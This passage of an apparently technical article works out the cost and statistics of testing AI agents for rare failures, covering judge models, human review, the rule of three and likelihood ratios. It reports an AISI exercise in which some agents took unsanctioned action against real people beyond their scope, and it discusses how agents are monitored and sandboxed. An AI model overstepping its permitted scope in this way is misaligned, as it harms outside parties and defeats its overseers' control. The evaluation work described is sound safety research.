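Providers limit how many machines a customer can run at once. E2B allows 100 sandboxes on its $150-a-month plan, expandable to 1,100. Modal allows 10,000 containers on a $250-a-month plan, but only 50 GPUs. On 50 GPUs, 10,000 MLE-bench attempts would take 200 days. Even with unlimited machines, a test takes at least as long as its longest episode, which for MLE-bench is a full day.

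Model providers also set *rate limits*, which cap the requests or tokens a customer can send per minute. The server agent processes an average of 141,000 tokens a minute, nearly all of them cached. Under a limit of 10 million tokens a minute, about 70 episodes can run at once if cached tokens count towards the limit, and nearly 2,900 if they don't. Staggering the starts also helps, because the last call of an episode contains almost twice as many tokens as the average call. When a tester exceeds the limit, calls have to wait, and a long wait can let the cache expire and raise the token bill.

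Tests take longer than the formula predicts. METR runs about 1,000 episodes when it measures a new model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the episodes should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Part of that time goes into preparing the agent and reviewing suspicious episodes. The rest goes into restarts, because the infrastructure breaks or the tasks need fixing.

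### Episodes that don't count

An episode is *invalid* if a fault in the test, such as a crashed sandbox or a missing file, prevents it from showing how the agent would behave under the stated conditions. If each episode costs c and a share v of episodes is valid, the cost per valid episode is c ÷ v. The server episode costs $5.05, so a valid one costs $5.61 if 90% are valid and $8.42 if 60% are.

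These figures assume invalid episodes cost as much as valid ones. An episode that crashes at the fiftieth call costs about $1.80, because the expensive rereading comes later. If 20% of episodes crash at that point, each valid episode costs $5.50 instead of the $6.31 that the formula gives.

Kapoor and colleagues found that on three of their benchmarks, agents met at least one environmental barrier, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. Hugging Face's article describes this as 40% of runs on two benchmarks, which overstates the problem. If agents failed half of all tasks, 40% of those failures would be only 20% of the total. Not every barrier makes an episode invalid, either. Kapoor and colleagues count CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, which an agent would also meet on the real web.

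Besides requiring paid replacements, discarding episodes can bias the measured failure rate if the faults and the failures are related. Suppose a fault makes ordinary cleanup commands fail in 1,000 of 10,000 server episodes. The agent deletes the backups once in 10,000 episodes when the commands work, but once in 500 when they don't, because it resorts to more drastic commands. The tester can expect 0.9 failures in the 9,000 episodes without the fault and 2 in the 1,000 with it. Discarding the faulty episodes gives a rate of 1 in 10,000, while keeping them gives 2.9 in 10,000. If real servers have the same fault just as often, the higher rate is correct.

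In one real test, a faulty prompt may have contributed to the agents' misbehavior. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules, but it adds that the mistake can't fully explain the behavior, since some agents acted this way even with the right instructions. A tester who discarded every run with a faulty prompt could have lost some of the most important observations.

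An agent's failure can also cause an infrastructure error. An agent that deletes the backups and then a system file might crash the sandbox, and the scaffold would record only the infrastructure error. Time limits can have a similar effect. E2B's entry-level plan stops a sandbox after one hour, which would cut off server episodes that run a little longer. If agents that struggle take longer and are also more likely to delete the wrong files, failures will be more common in the lost episodes than in the rest.

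Counting every discarded episode as a failure would remove the bias, but if 1,000 of 10,000 episodes were discarded, the measured failure rate would be at least 10%, too high to support a claim that failures are rare. It is better to decide before the test which faults make an episode invalid, and to choose ones that the agent can't influence, such as an outage at the model provider. The tester should still check the discarded episodes for failures and report how many there were.

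### Building and checking the environment

Few estimates of set-up labor have been published. Kapoor and colleagues put it at up to a person-week per benchmark, which their shared software cut to hours. At $120 an hour, the rate Ord used for a software engineer, a 40-hour week costs $4,800, the same as 950 server episodes. A week of set-up would therefore make up most of the cost of a 100-episode test but add less than a tenth to the cost of a 10,000-episode one.

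That week covers an existing benchmark, whose tasks are already written. Writing new tasks takes more time, depending on how many different ones the test needs. If an engineer needs four hours to write and check one server task, then 100 tasks cost $48,000, about as much as the tokens for 10,000 episodes. Repeating a single task 10,000 times avoids nearly all of this labor, but the developer learns about only one situation.

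Some benchmarks also pay people to attempt the tasks. METR collected 71 expert attempts for RE-Bench to compare agents with people. At up to 8 hours each, these could have taken 568 hours, which would cost $68,000 at the same hourly rate. A test of rare failures doesn't need that comparison, but someone still has to confirm that the agent can complete the task without causing the failure event.

For the server, an engineer could write three short scripts to stand in for the agent. The first frees the disk space safely, to show that the task is possible. The second deletes a backup, to show that the grading detects the deletion. The third does nothing, and the grading should record neither a success nor a failure event. This last check matters because grading can pass an agent that did nothing. Hugging Face reports that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version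 of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

Skipping these checks can waste a whole set of episodes. Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after paying for their τ-bench runs that one scaffold contained examples from the benchmark, and they had to exclude all of that scaffold's results.

### Isolation and supervision

AISI ran its agents in virtual machines, and none of them tried to break out. They acted through internet access that AISI had deliberately granted, so a stronger sandbox would not have prevented the incident. AISI is instead adding finer control over what agents can reach on the network, monitoring that can block actions during an episode, and extra checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It has not published the cost of these measures, but rough estimates are possible for the server test.

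Network controls cost almost nothing here because the agent can free disk space without internet access, so the tester can turn that access off. Other tasks require outside software or documents, so engineers have to prepare local copies or maintain a list of permitted sites, and make sure the restrictions don't make the task impossible. Restrictions can also hide failures that involve the open internet, which matters if the deployed agent will have access to it.

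Live monitoring adds a cost to every episode. If a second model reads each new command and its output once, it processes about 158,500 tokens, which cost 63 cents at the input price of Opus 5.5. That is nearly six times the price of the container, and it excludes the cost of the monitor's own output. A smaller model would be cheaper but might miss more problems.

Somebody also has to be available to respond to alerts. With 100 sandboxes in parallel, the 10,000 episodes take 100 hours, and keeping one engineer on duty throughout costs $12,000, or $1.20 per episode. With 1,000 sandboxes the cost falls to 12 cents per episode, but the engineer is responsible for ten times as many agents at once. AISI terminated all its runs within an hour of the first alert, and in an hour 1,000 parallel sandboxes would complete about 1,000 more server episodes.

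## What does grading cost, and how much human work remains?

When a server episode ends, the tester still has to find out whether the agent deleted or overwrote a backup. A script can do this for a fraction of a cent, and a judge model can read the whole record for about 63 cents. An engineer who spends 20 minutes on it at $120 an hour costs $40, eight times as much as the episode.

| Grader | Cost per episode | Cost for 10,000 episodes | Main weakness |
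|---|---|---|---|
| Script | under $0.01 | under $100 | Finds only what somebody wrote a check for |
| Judge model | $0.63 | $6,300 | Misses some failures and flags some clean episodes |
| Engineer, 20 minutes | $40 | $400,000 | Can't read a long record in full |

### What a script can check

The simplest script compares the backup directory before and after the episode. If the agent deletes a backup and then restores it from a copy, the script finds no difference, but the deletion still counts as a failure. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) makes the same objection to benchmarks that score computer-using agents only on the final state. This is easy to fix on the server, where the operating system can log every deletion and overwrite in the directory as it happens. A script that searches the log should find practically every failure the rule covers.

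Scripts do worse when the rule is broader. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer-support desk and produced 400 records, 100 of them clean and 300 with one deliberately inserted fault each. A script with eight rules caught every fault of four types, such as a refund issued without an eligibility check, but none of the other two types. One was an invented promise to the customer, which the script missed because no rule covered the text of the reply. In the other, the agent looked up the order when it should have looked up the refund policy. An extra rule about the sequence of steps caught all 50 of these lookups, but it also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that the original rules had passed.

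A script can also reduce how much people have to read. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) forbids agents from using the original authors' code when they reproduce a paper. A script searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses, and people reviewed the matches. They found 10 violations in 646 runs. This check would have missed an agent that found the same code at an unlisted address.

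### What a judge model costs

A judge model reads the 158,500 tokens of the finished record once, so its input costs 63 cents, the same as a live monitor's. A verdict of 1,000 tokens adds 2 cents. Grading suits batch processing because each record needs only one request. At half price, the batched total would be about 33 cents.

Grading costs much more when the judge has to check many criteria. PaperBench has an average of 416 criteria per paper, and its judge makes a separate call for each one, so grading one attempt takes about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. At March 2025 prices, this cost $66 with OpenAI's o3-mini and about $830 with the larger model o1, or $1,320 and $16,600 for one attempt at each of the 20 papers. An attempt by an o1 agent cost about $400, so grading it with o1 would have cost about twice as much as running it. The same number of tokens would cost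 $240 at the September 2026 price of Claude Opus 5.5, without caching.

Starace and colleagues compared the judges with human grades using F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of true positives it finds. o1 scored 0.84, barely higher than the cheaper o3-mini at 0.83. GPT-4o cost $120 per paper and scored 0.73. All the judges were far cheaper than human experts, who needed tens of hours per attempt. At $120 an hour, twenty hours of expert grading would cost $2,400.

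The 83% accuracy that o3-mini achieved may be enough for a score averaged over hundreds of criteria, where errors partly cancel, but it would not be enough for detecting rare failures. A judge that wrongly flagged 17% of clean server episodes would produce about 500 false alarms in 3,000 episodes.

### How often judges are wrong

A judge's accuracy depends on what it sees and how it is instructed. Mohammadi gave one mid-sized open model only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and the model flagged 61% of the faulty records and 33% of the clean ones. With the full record and an instruction to check each step, the same model flagged 86% of the faulty records and none of the 100 clean ones. It still missed most of the invented promises. It caught one wording all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 records.

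A high detection rate is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate. A smaller model in the same study flagged 99% of the faulty records, but it also flagged every clean one. Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty record with the clean record it came from, and subtracts the share of clean originals flagged from the share of faulty copies flagged. For the smaller model, the difference was about zero.

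Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined the automated quality check on their company's food-ordering agent. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the check's judge model noted suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 described errors in the customer's cart or in how the agent confirmed orders. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The software that issued the final verdict did not use the judge's scores, so none of these notes affected the verdict. This is a small study of one product, but testers elsewhere could easily make the same mistake. A judge for the server test needs an explicit question about deleted backups, and the answer has to be included in the failure count.

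Long records may be harder to judge. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges on web-browsing records. The judges recognized 84% to 88% of successful episodes among the shortest third of records, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they caution that it doesn't show that length caused the drop. The analysis also measured how well judges recognize success rather than harm. Still, a tester shouldn't assume that a judge checked on short records will work as well on a record of 158,500 tokens.

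Published agreement rates can overstate how well a judge detects rare failures. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, a judge agreed with human annotators on 97% of tasks in a sample of 100 records. That is a good result when successes and failures are both common. But if only one server episode in 1,000 contains a failure, a judge that never flags anything agrees with a perfect reviewer 99.9% of the time.

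### False alarms

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 episodes with no failures, and showing that it is at most 1 in 100,000 takes 299,572. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of these episodes, people must review about 30 false alarms in the smaller test and about 3,000 in the larger one. At 20 minutes each, the reviews take 10 hours for the smaller test and 1,000 hours, or half a working year, for the larger. They add 40 cents to the average cost of an episode, which brings the total for the judge and human review to about a dollar per episode.

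The false-alarm rate is hard to estimate precisely. Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean records, but a true rate of up to 3.6% is consistent with that result. At 3.6%, the larger test would produce nearly 10,800 false alarms, which would take 3,600 hours to review.

Twenty minutes seems reasonable for answering a single question about a known part of the record, since Starace and colleagues split their criteria until they estimated that an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. Reading the whole example record would take over eight hours at ordinary reading speed, because it is about 120,000 words long if a token is three quarters of a word. The judge therefore has to point to the suspicious command, and the reviewer reads that command and the text around it.

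The tester could try to avoid these reviews by subtracting the expected number of false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction, which dates from 1978. If s is the sensitivity (the share of real failures the judge flags), f is the false-alarm rate and p is the failure rate, then

share flagged = s·p + f·(1 − p), so p = (share flagged − f) ÷ (s − f)

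This works for common failures but not for rare ones. Suppose s is 80% and f is 1%. In 10,000 episodes, the tester can expect 108 flags if the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and 100 flags if it is zero. Chance alone moves the count by about 10 in either direction, so the tester can't reliably tell the two cases apart. If the judge flags 95 episodes, the formula gives a negative failure rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a similar problem. Three of four corrected rates for one catalog fell below zero because the correction used only three labeled examples of one class.

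The tester also has to estimate s and f from records that people have labeled. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that running the judge on more outputs can't remove the uncertainty from a small labeled set. So for rare failures, people have to read the flagged episodes.

A second judge could reread the 3,000 flagged records before human review, at a cost of about $1,900. If it cleared 90% of the false alarms, the 1,000 hours of human review would fall to 100, saving $108,000 at an engineer's rate. But it would also clear some real failures. If each judge independently catches 80% of failures, only 64% would be flagged by both and reach a human reviewer.

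### Missed failures

If grading catches 80% of failures, an agent that fails once in 1,000 episodes produces a detected failure once in 1,250. Ruling out that lower rate takes 3,744 episodes without a detected failure, compared with 2,995 if grading caught every failure. The number of episodes needed is proportional to 1/s, where s is the share of failures that grading catches.

A server episode costs $5.05 to run and $0.63 to judge, or $5.68 in total. If the judge catches 80% of failures, getting as much evidence as one perfectly judged episode would provide costs $5.68 / 0.8 = $7.10. Ignoring false alarms, a judge that catches 95% of failures would be worth using at up to about $1.70 per record. Above that price, it would be cheaper to keep the weaker judge and run more episodes.

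To measure sensitivity, the tester gives the judge records that contain known failures and counts how many it flags. If it flags 80 out of 100, the 95% lower limit on its sensitivity is about 72%. A cautious tester would plan with 72%, which raises the number of episodes to about 4,160. Supporting a claim of 80% takes at least 14 known failures, and the judge has to flag them all. (A judge with exactly 80% sensitivity would do so 4.4% of the time.)

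Real failures are expensive to collect because they are rare. If the server agent deletes backups once in 10,000 episodes, collecting 14 examples takes about 140,000 episodes and $700,000. The tester must also find the examples without relying on the judge under test, since a judge measured only on failures it found itself will appear to miss nothing. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 agent records for problems, and people then checked a sample of what it flagged. Their check measured how often the flags were right, but not how many problems the model missed.

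Adversarial tests are a cheaper source of failures. At the 2.9% rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 480 episodes would yield 14 examples. Inserting failures by hand is even cheaper. For the server, an engineer could take a clean episode, add a command that deletes a backup, and replay the remaining commands so that the later output is consistent with the deletion.

Inserted failures may be easier to detect than real ones. In Mohammadi's study, the step-checking judge flagged 44 of 50 records in which the agent had been made to stop too early. When a real model drove the agent, the judge flagged only 6 of the 13 early stops that the rule-based checker found. In the other 7, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that read as though it had resolved the case, which the inserted failures never did. Thirteen episodes is a small sample, and the same model acted as both agent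 and judge. Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,400 episodes at the judge's 88% sensitivity to inserted failures, and about 6,500 at its 46% sensitivity to real ones.

A judge's sensitivity can also change when the software that runs its model is updated. Mohammadi reran the judge that saw only the final reply, using a newer version of this software but the same model and instructions. On faults that left the reply unchanged, its flag rates fell from 34–76%, depending on the fault, to 20–26%. The judge could not have detected these faults in either run, so it had become less likely to flag replies in general. A tester should therefore record the software version and measure sensitivity again after an update.

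### Two-stage review

In *two-stage review*, a cheap judge screens every episode, and people read all the episodes it flags plus a random sample of the rest. The sample shows how much the judge might have missed, including kinds of failure that nobody thought to insert.

Suppose the judge screens 10,000 server episodes and flags 100. People read these in about 33 hours. They then read 299 randomly chosen unflagged episodes and find no failures. The tester can now say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the unflagged episodes contain a failure. But 1% of 9,900 is 99 episodes, so the judge could still have missed dozens of deleted backups. A stronger statement needs a much larger sample:

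| Rate of missed failures to rule out | Unflagged episodes to read | Hours at 20 minutes each | Cost at $120 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100 | $12,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 998 | $120,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 9,985 | $1.2 million |

To rule out missed failures at a rate of 1 in 1,000 from the sample alone, people have to read 2,995 episodes, as many as they would without a judge. The estimated reading time is optimistic, because reviewers have no flagged command to start from in an unflagged record. The tester could ask the judge to list the riskiest commands in every record, but then reviewers would probably miss whatever the judge missed.

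A small sample is still worth reading because it can reveal common failures that the judge misses. If a judge misses a kind of failure that occurs in 10% of episodes, someone who reads 20 episodes has an 88% chance of seeing it at least once. Zhang and colleagues' quality check would probably have failed such a test. Claims about rare failures have to rest mainly on the judge's measured sensitivity, or on a script as reliable as the server's deletion log.

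The sample can include some kinds of episodes at a higher rate than others. People could read one in five of the unflagged episodes in which the agent entered the backup directory, and one in a hundred of the others. Each failure found among the others would count as 100, because it stands for 100 episodes. Ameur and colleagues recommend random audits with known probabilities like these because they give an unbiased estimate even if the judge is poor. In their simulations, people labeled a random 12% of episodes, and the estimated success rates were off by about 2 percentage points on average. Correcting the judge with a separate set of 600 to 4,800 labeled records left errors of 8 to 19 points. Although small for a success rate, an error of 2 points is 20 times a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

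### Repeating judge calls

A judge model can give different verdicts on the same record, so the tester might pay for several and combine them. If the record is still in the cache, each repeat costs about 6 cents for input plus 2 cents for the verdict.

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of judge calls among many items. Its method gives more calls to items whose scores vary more. At each step, it picks the item with the largest σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the judge's scores for that item and n is the number of calls the item has already received. Because the variances are unknown at first, the method starts by dividing calls evenly and estimates the variances from the scores.

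The researchers tested the method on 1,000 chatbot responses, drawing from 30 stored ratings of each. With GPT-4.1 nano judging helpfulness, the largest error was 0.265 points after 50,000 calls, compared with 0.291 points after 100,000 evenly divided calls, so the method needed about half as many calls. But its opening phase, which divides calls evenly, took about 20 calls per response, and the researchers chose that length because it worked well in their experiments. Twenty cached readings of a server record would cost about $2.20, more than three times the price of a single verdict. The experiment also measured average quality scores, whereas the server test has a yes-or-no question.

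Repeating the judge's calls helps only if its mistakes vary from call to call. If the judge misses a failure every time, its verdicts have no variance, so this method would make few further calls on that failure. Mohammadi took the majority verdict of three calls, which tripled the running time without a measurable gain in accuracy. Of the 42 invented promises that the majority missed, 32 were missed by all three calls.

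A better rule was to flag a record if any of the three calls flagged it. This raised detection of invented promises from 16% to 36%, and false alarms from 1% to 2% of clean records. The rule makes sense when people check every flag anyway, but on the server each additional percentage point of false alarms adds 40 cents per episode in review time.

### Reviewers, written rules and pay

Human graders disagree too. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labeled 931 records as successes or failures, with two to four students on each record. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and the students settled the remaining cases by discussion. In a test of rare failures, one disputed episode can determine whether the whole set counts as free of failures. If the written rule doesn't settle that case, the tester will be tempted to interpret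 it in the way that preserves the result.

Writing such rules can take longer than applying them. PaperBench's grading criteria took several weeks per paper to write, with help from one of that paper's original authors. The server rule is much shorter, but the tester should still try it on a few dozen difficult records and revise it wherever reviewers disagree.

People and a judge can be compared fairly only if both work from the same material. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts independently labeled the same 100 records without seeing the judge's verdicts. They received the same instructions, criteria and lists of database changes as the judge, so differences in information could not explain any disagreement. Hiding verdicts is harder in two-stage review, because a reviewer who receives only flagged records knows the judge's verdict. Mixing in unflagged records and a few planted failures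 helps. The planted failures also show whether reviewers have stopped paying attention after hundreds of false alarms.

The issues reviewers flag need checking as well. Reviewers of one batch of Zhang and colleagues' ordering conversations raised 147 suspected issues, but a second check, designed to refute them, confirmed only 85.

Having two people read every flag doubles the labor, to 2,000 hours for the 3,000 false alarms in the larger test. That would cost $240,000 at an engineer's $120 an hour, or $60,000 at $30 an hour if less specialized reviewers can apply the rule. Saha and colleagues use $5 per human judgment to illustrate the cost of rating chatbot responses. At $120 an hour, $5 pays for two and a half minutes, which is hardly enough time to find the relevant part of a server record.

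## How many episodes does a claim about a low failure rate require?

To claim that the server agent deletes backups in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes, a tester needs 2,995 episodes without a failure. If the agent's true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, that many episodes would have no failures only 5% of the time, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. So if the claim is false, the tester has at most a 5% chance of making it.

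### Counting clean episodes

Setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that n independent episodes are all clean, equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is approximately 3/p. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. Equivalently, after n episodes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

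Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule for doctors in 1983. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell the 1983 example of a new contrast medium, a substance given to patients to make tissue visible on scans. The old medium caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one caused none in its first 167. The upper bound for the new medium is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the old medium's rate, so these data don't show that the new one is safer. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the rule gives an upper bound of 10%, compared with an exact bound of 9.5%.

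| Failure rate to rule out | Episodes with no failures | Episodes if the plan allows one failure | Episodes if it allows two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 | about 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 474,000 | about 630,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | about 4.74 million | about 6.3 million |

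Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the number of failure-free episodes needed to support a claimed failure rate below 1 in 1,000 from 2,995 to 4,603, while a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many episodes. Chang (2026) stresses in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* that no number of failure-free episodes can show that the rate is zero.

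In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) apply the rule of three to agents that configure computer networks. They record whether each run damages other customers' services and name a target of about 1 damaging run in 100,000. Their pilot had 20, 6 or 4 runs per condition, depending on the task, and found no damage. With no damage in 20 runs, the upper bound on the rate of damaging runs is 14%; with none in four, it is 53%. The team credits the network's design, which isolates customers from one another. They may well be right, but the support for that explanation comes from how the network works, because even a common failure could easily not have occurred in so few runs.

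### When a failure occurs

A plan that allows no failures will often reject a good agent. Suppose the server agent's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of what the claim allows. It will complete all 2,995 episodes without a failure only 74% of the time, so about one test in four will fail to support a true claim. To pass 95% of the time, the agent would need a failure rate of about 1 in 58,000.

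The tester can plan for one failure instead. The count then comes from the chance of seeing either none or one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives about 4,740 episodes, 58% more than before. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 now passes 92% of the time.

The tester has to choose between these plans in advance. If one failure occurs in a test of 2,995 episodes, the upper bound rises to about 1 in 630. Running another 1,745 episodes without a failure doesn't fully support the original claim, because a tester who extends tests this way would pass an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 about 7.6% of the time. Keeping that error rate to 5% requires a method designed for such extensions.

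When a developer changes an agent in response to a failure, the count of failure-free episodes starts again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that running the software for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair. If the developer rewrites the server agent's instructions after it deletes a backup, the failure-free episodes from before the rewrite don't count towards a claim about the new version.

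### Bounding, estimating and comparing

Bounding a failure rate takes fewer episodes than estimating it or showing that a new version has a lower one:

| Claim | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995, all clean |
| The failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, with a standard error of 25% | 16,000 |
| A new version fails once in 2,000 episodes, the old one once in 1,000 | 37,000 for each version |

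To estimate a rate, the tester has to see failures. In n episodes, the expected number is n·p, and chance moves the count by about the square root of that number. The relative error ε is therefore about 1/√(n·p), which gives

n ≈ 1/(p·ε²)

With p = 1 in 1,000 and ε = 25%, n is 16,000, and the tester can expect 16 failures. If exactly 16 occur, the 95% confidence interval is 0.57 to 1.62 failures per 1,000 episodes. Narrowing the interval to about 25% on either side of the estimate takes roughly 61,000 episodes.

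Showing a small improvement takes even more trials, because chance affects the failure counts of both versions and can easily hide the difference between them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that showing a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes 3,679 trials per version, with an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real and a 5% chance of reporting one if there is none. For a drop from 0.1% to 0.05%, the same formula gives about 37,000 trials per version, or 74,000 in total. Larger improvements take fewer trials, with a drop from 0.1% to 0.01% requiring roughly 8,400 per version.

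If two versions each run the same number of episodes without a failure, the results can't show which version fails less often, because both give the same upper bound on the failure rate. But if the developer already knows from long use that the old version fails once in 1,000 episodes, 2,995 episodes without a failure are enough to show that the new version is an improvement.

### Likelihood ratios

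Kaur also audited eight suites of test prompts, most of them designed to provoke harmful answers from language models. Each suite contains between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Kaur assumed the harm rates rather than measuring them, so the audit shows only what suites of these sizes could detect. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, a suite of 313 prompts has a 73.1% chance of producing no harmful answer, and the largest suite has a 12.2% chance. At a rate of 1 in 100, this chance is below 5% for seven of the eight suites.

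Kaur then asks how far a clean result should change somebody's mind. The measure is a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result at a dangerous failure rate p divided by its probability at an acceptable rate r·p, where r is a fraction such as one half:

Λ = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − r·p)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of the dangerous rate by Λ gives the new odds. Suppose the server agent fails either once in 1,000 episodes or once in 2,000, and the tester considers the two equally likely. After 2,995 episodes without a failure, Λ is 0.22, so the tester should give the higher rate an 18% chance. People who read a 95% bound as a 95% probability would expect 5%. The chance is higher because even the safer agent would get through that many episodes without a failure only 22% of the time, so the result is somewhat surprising at either rate. If the alternative were an agent that never fails, Λ would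 be 0.05.

Reaching a given Λ takes about −ln(Λ) ÷ [p·(1 − r)] clean episodes. With the same two rates, halving the odds that the agent has the dangerous rate takes 1,386 episodes, cutting them by a factor of 10 takes 4,602, and cutting them by a factor of 100 takes 9,204. Kaur derives the factor from the stakes. If deploying an unsafe agent would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the prior odds are even, the developer should require a factor of 100.

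The two methods also give different results when a failure occurs. One failure in 2,995 episodes raises the upper bound to 1 in 630, but the likelihood ratio still favors the safer rate by about 2.2 to 1, because the expected number of failures is three at the dangerous rate and one and a half at the safer rate. The likelihood ratio compares only the two rates the tester picked. A confidence bound requires no choice of alternative, so it is more suitable for a public claim that a rate is below some limit.

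Kaur's audit concerns single prompts. The same formulas work for agents if each episode counts as one trial, however many model calls it contains. Kaur similarly counts an expert human attacker who sends a hundred probes, adapting each to the last reply, as having run one trial. Thirty server episodes contain 3,000 model calls, but if all thirty are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate per episode is still 9.5%.

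Episodes cost more than prompts, so practical tests use fewer of them. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a feasible maximum. A test of that size that finds no failures can't halve the odds that the system fails at the dangerous rate if that rate is below about 1 in 72,000. With a maximum of 10,000 episodes, that threshold is about 1 in 7,200.

### Rates per episode, action or hour

Testers can also state a failure rate per action or per hour. If every action has the same independent chance q of causing the failure, an episode of k actions has a failure rate of

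p = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ ≈ k·q

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses this formula to convert failures per input into failures per flight. The server episode has 100 model calls and lasts an hour, so 1 failure in 1,000 episodes equals 1 in 1,000 hours or 1 in 100,000 calls. The rate per call looks more impressive but is no easier to establish, since it takes 299,572 calls without a failure, or 2,996 episodes.

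Converting between failure rates per episode and per action can mislead because an agent's actions aren't equally dangerous. Listing files, for example, can't delete a backup. If an average episode contains five deletion commands, a rate of 1 failure in 1,000 episodes is 1 in 5,000 deletions, and a task with fifty deletions could be about ten times as risky as an average episode. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar reason for stating aircraft failure rates per flight. Failures are most likely during take-off and landing, so a long flight isn't much more dangerous than a short one.

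Some published results omit the data needed to convert one failure rate into another. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, and the rate per response, which matters more to users, is unknown.

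It may be most useful to convert the failure rate per episode into the risk over a whole deployment. A company that runs the server agent 200 times a day runs 73,000 episodes a year. To keep the chance of losing any backups that year below 5%, it needs a failure rate below about 1 in 1.4 million, and supporting that claim takes about 4.3 million episodes without a failure. For any deployment with the same 5% limit, the test needs about 58 times as many episodes as the period of use it covers.

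### How much prior evidence can save

A confidence bound uses only the results of the test. A Bayesian analysis adds a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the tester believed about the failure rate before the test. Testers often use a beta distribution with parameters a and b. When a is 1, the 95% limit after n clean episodes is about 3/(n + b), so the prior acts like b extra clean episodes.

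Suppose the developer already has 2,000 clean episodes from the previous version of the server agent. If the developer treats them as just as informative as episodes from the new version, 995 new episodes are enough for a claim of 1 in 1,000. If each old episode counts as only a tenth of a new one, the test needs 2,795 new episodes. The developer can't determine from the clean episodes alone how much to discount the old ones.

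Even priors meant to express ignorance give different episode counts. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, the claim requires 2,994 episodes. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more probability near zero, so the claim requires only about 1,920. Winkler and colleagues conclude that neither kind of analysis is objective when there are no failures, and that testers should use what they already know.

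The contrast-medium example uses a prior whose mean equals the old medium's risk and which gives a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper limit falls to 0.11%, a sixteenth of the 1.8% from the rule of three. But the prior had set the limit at 0.75% before the first patient, well below what 167 patients could show on their own. In the same way, a developer who starts out 95% sure that the server agent fails less than once in 1,000 episodes doesn't need to run any episodes to make that claim.

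Littlewood and Strigini show how much a strong claim can depend on the prior. In their example, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing. To conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours, somebody must already have given it a 46% chance before the run. For the server agent, 2,995 clean episodes could support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100,000 only if the prior were equivalent to another 296,600 clean episodes.

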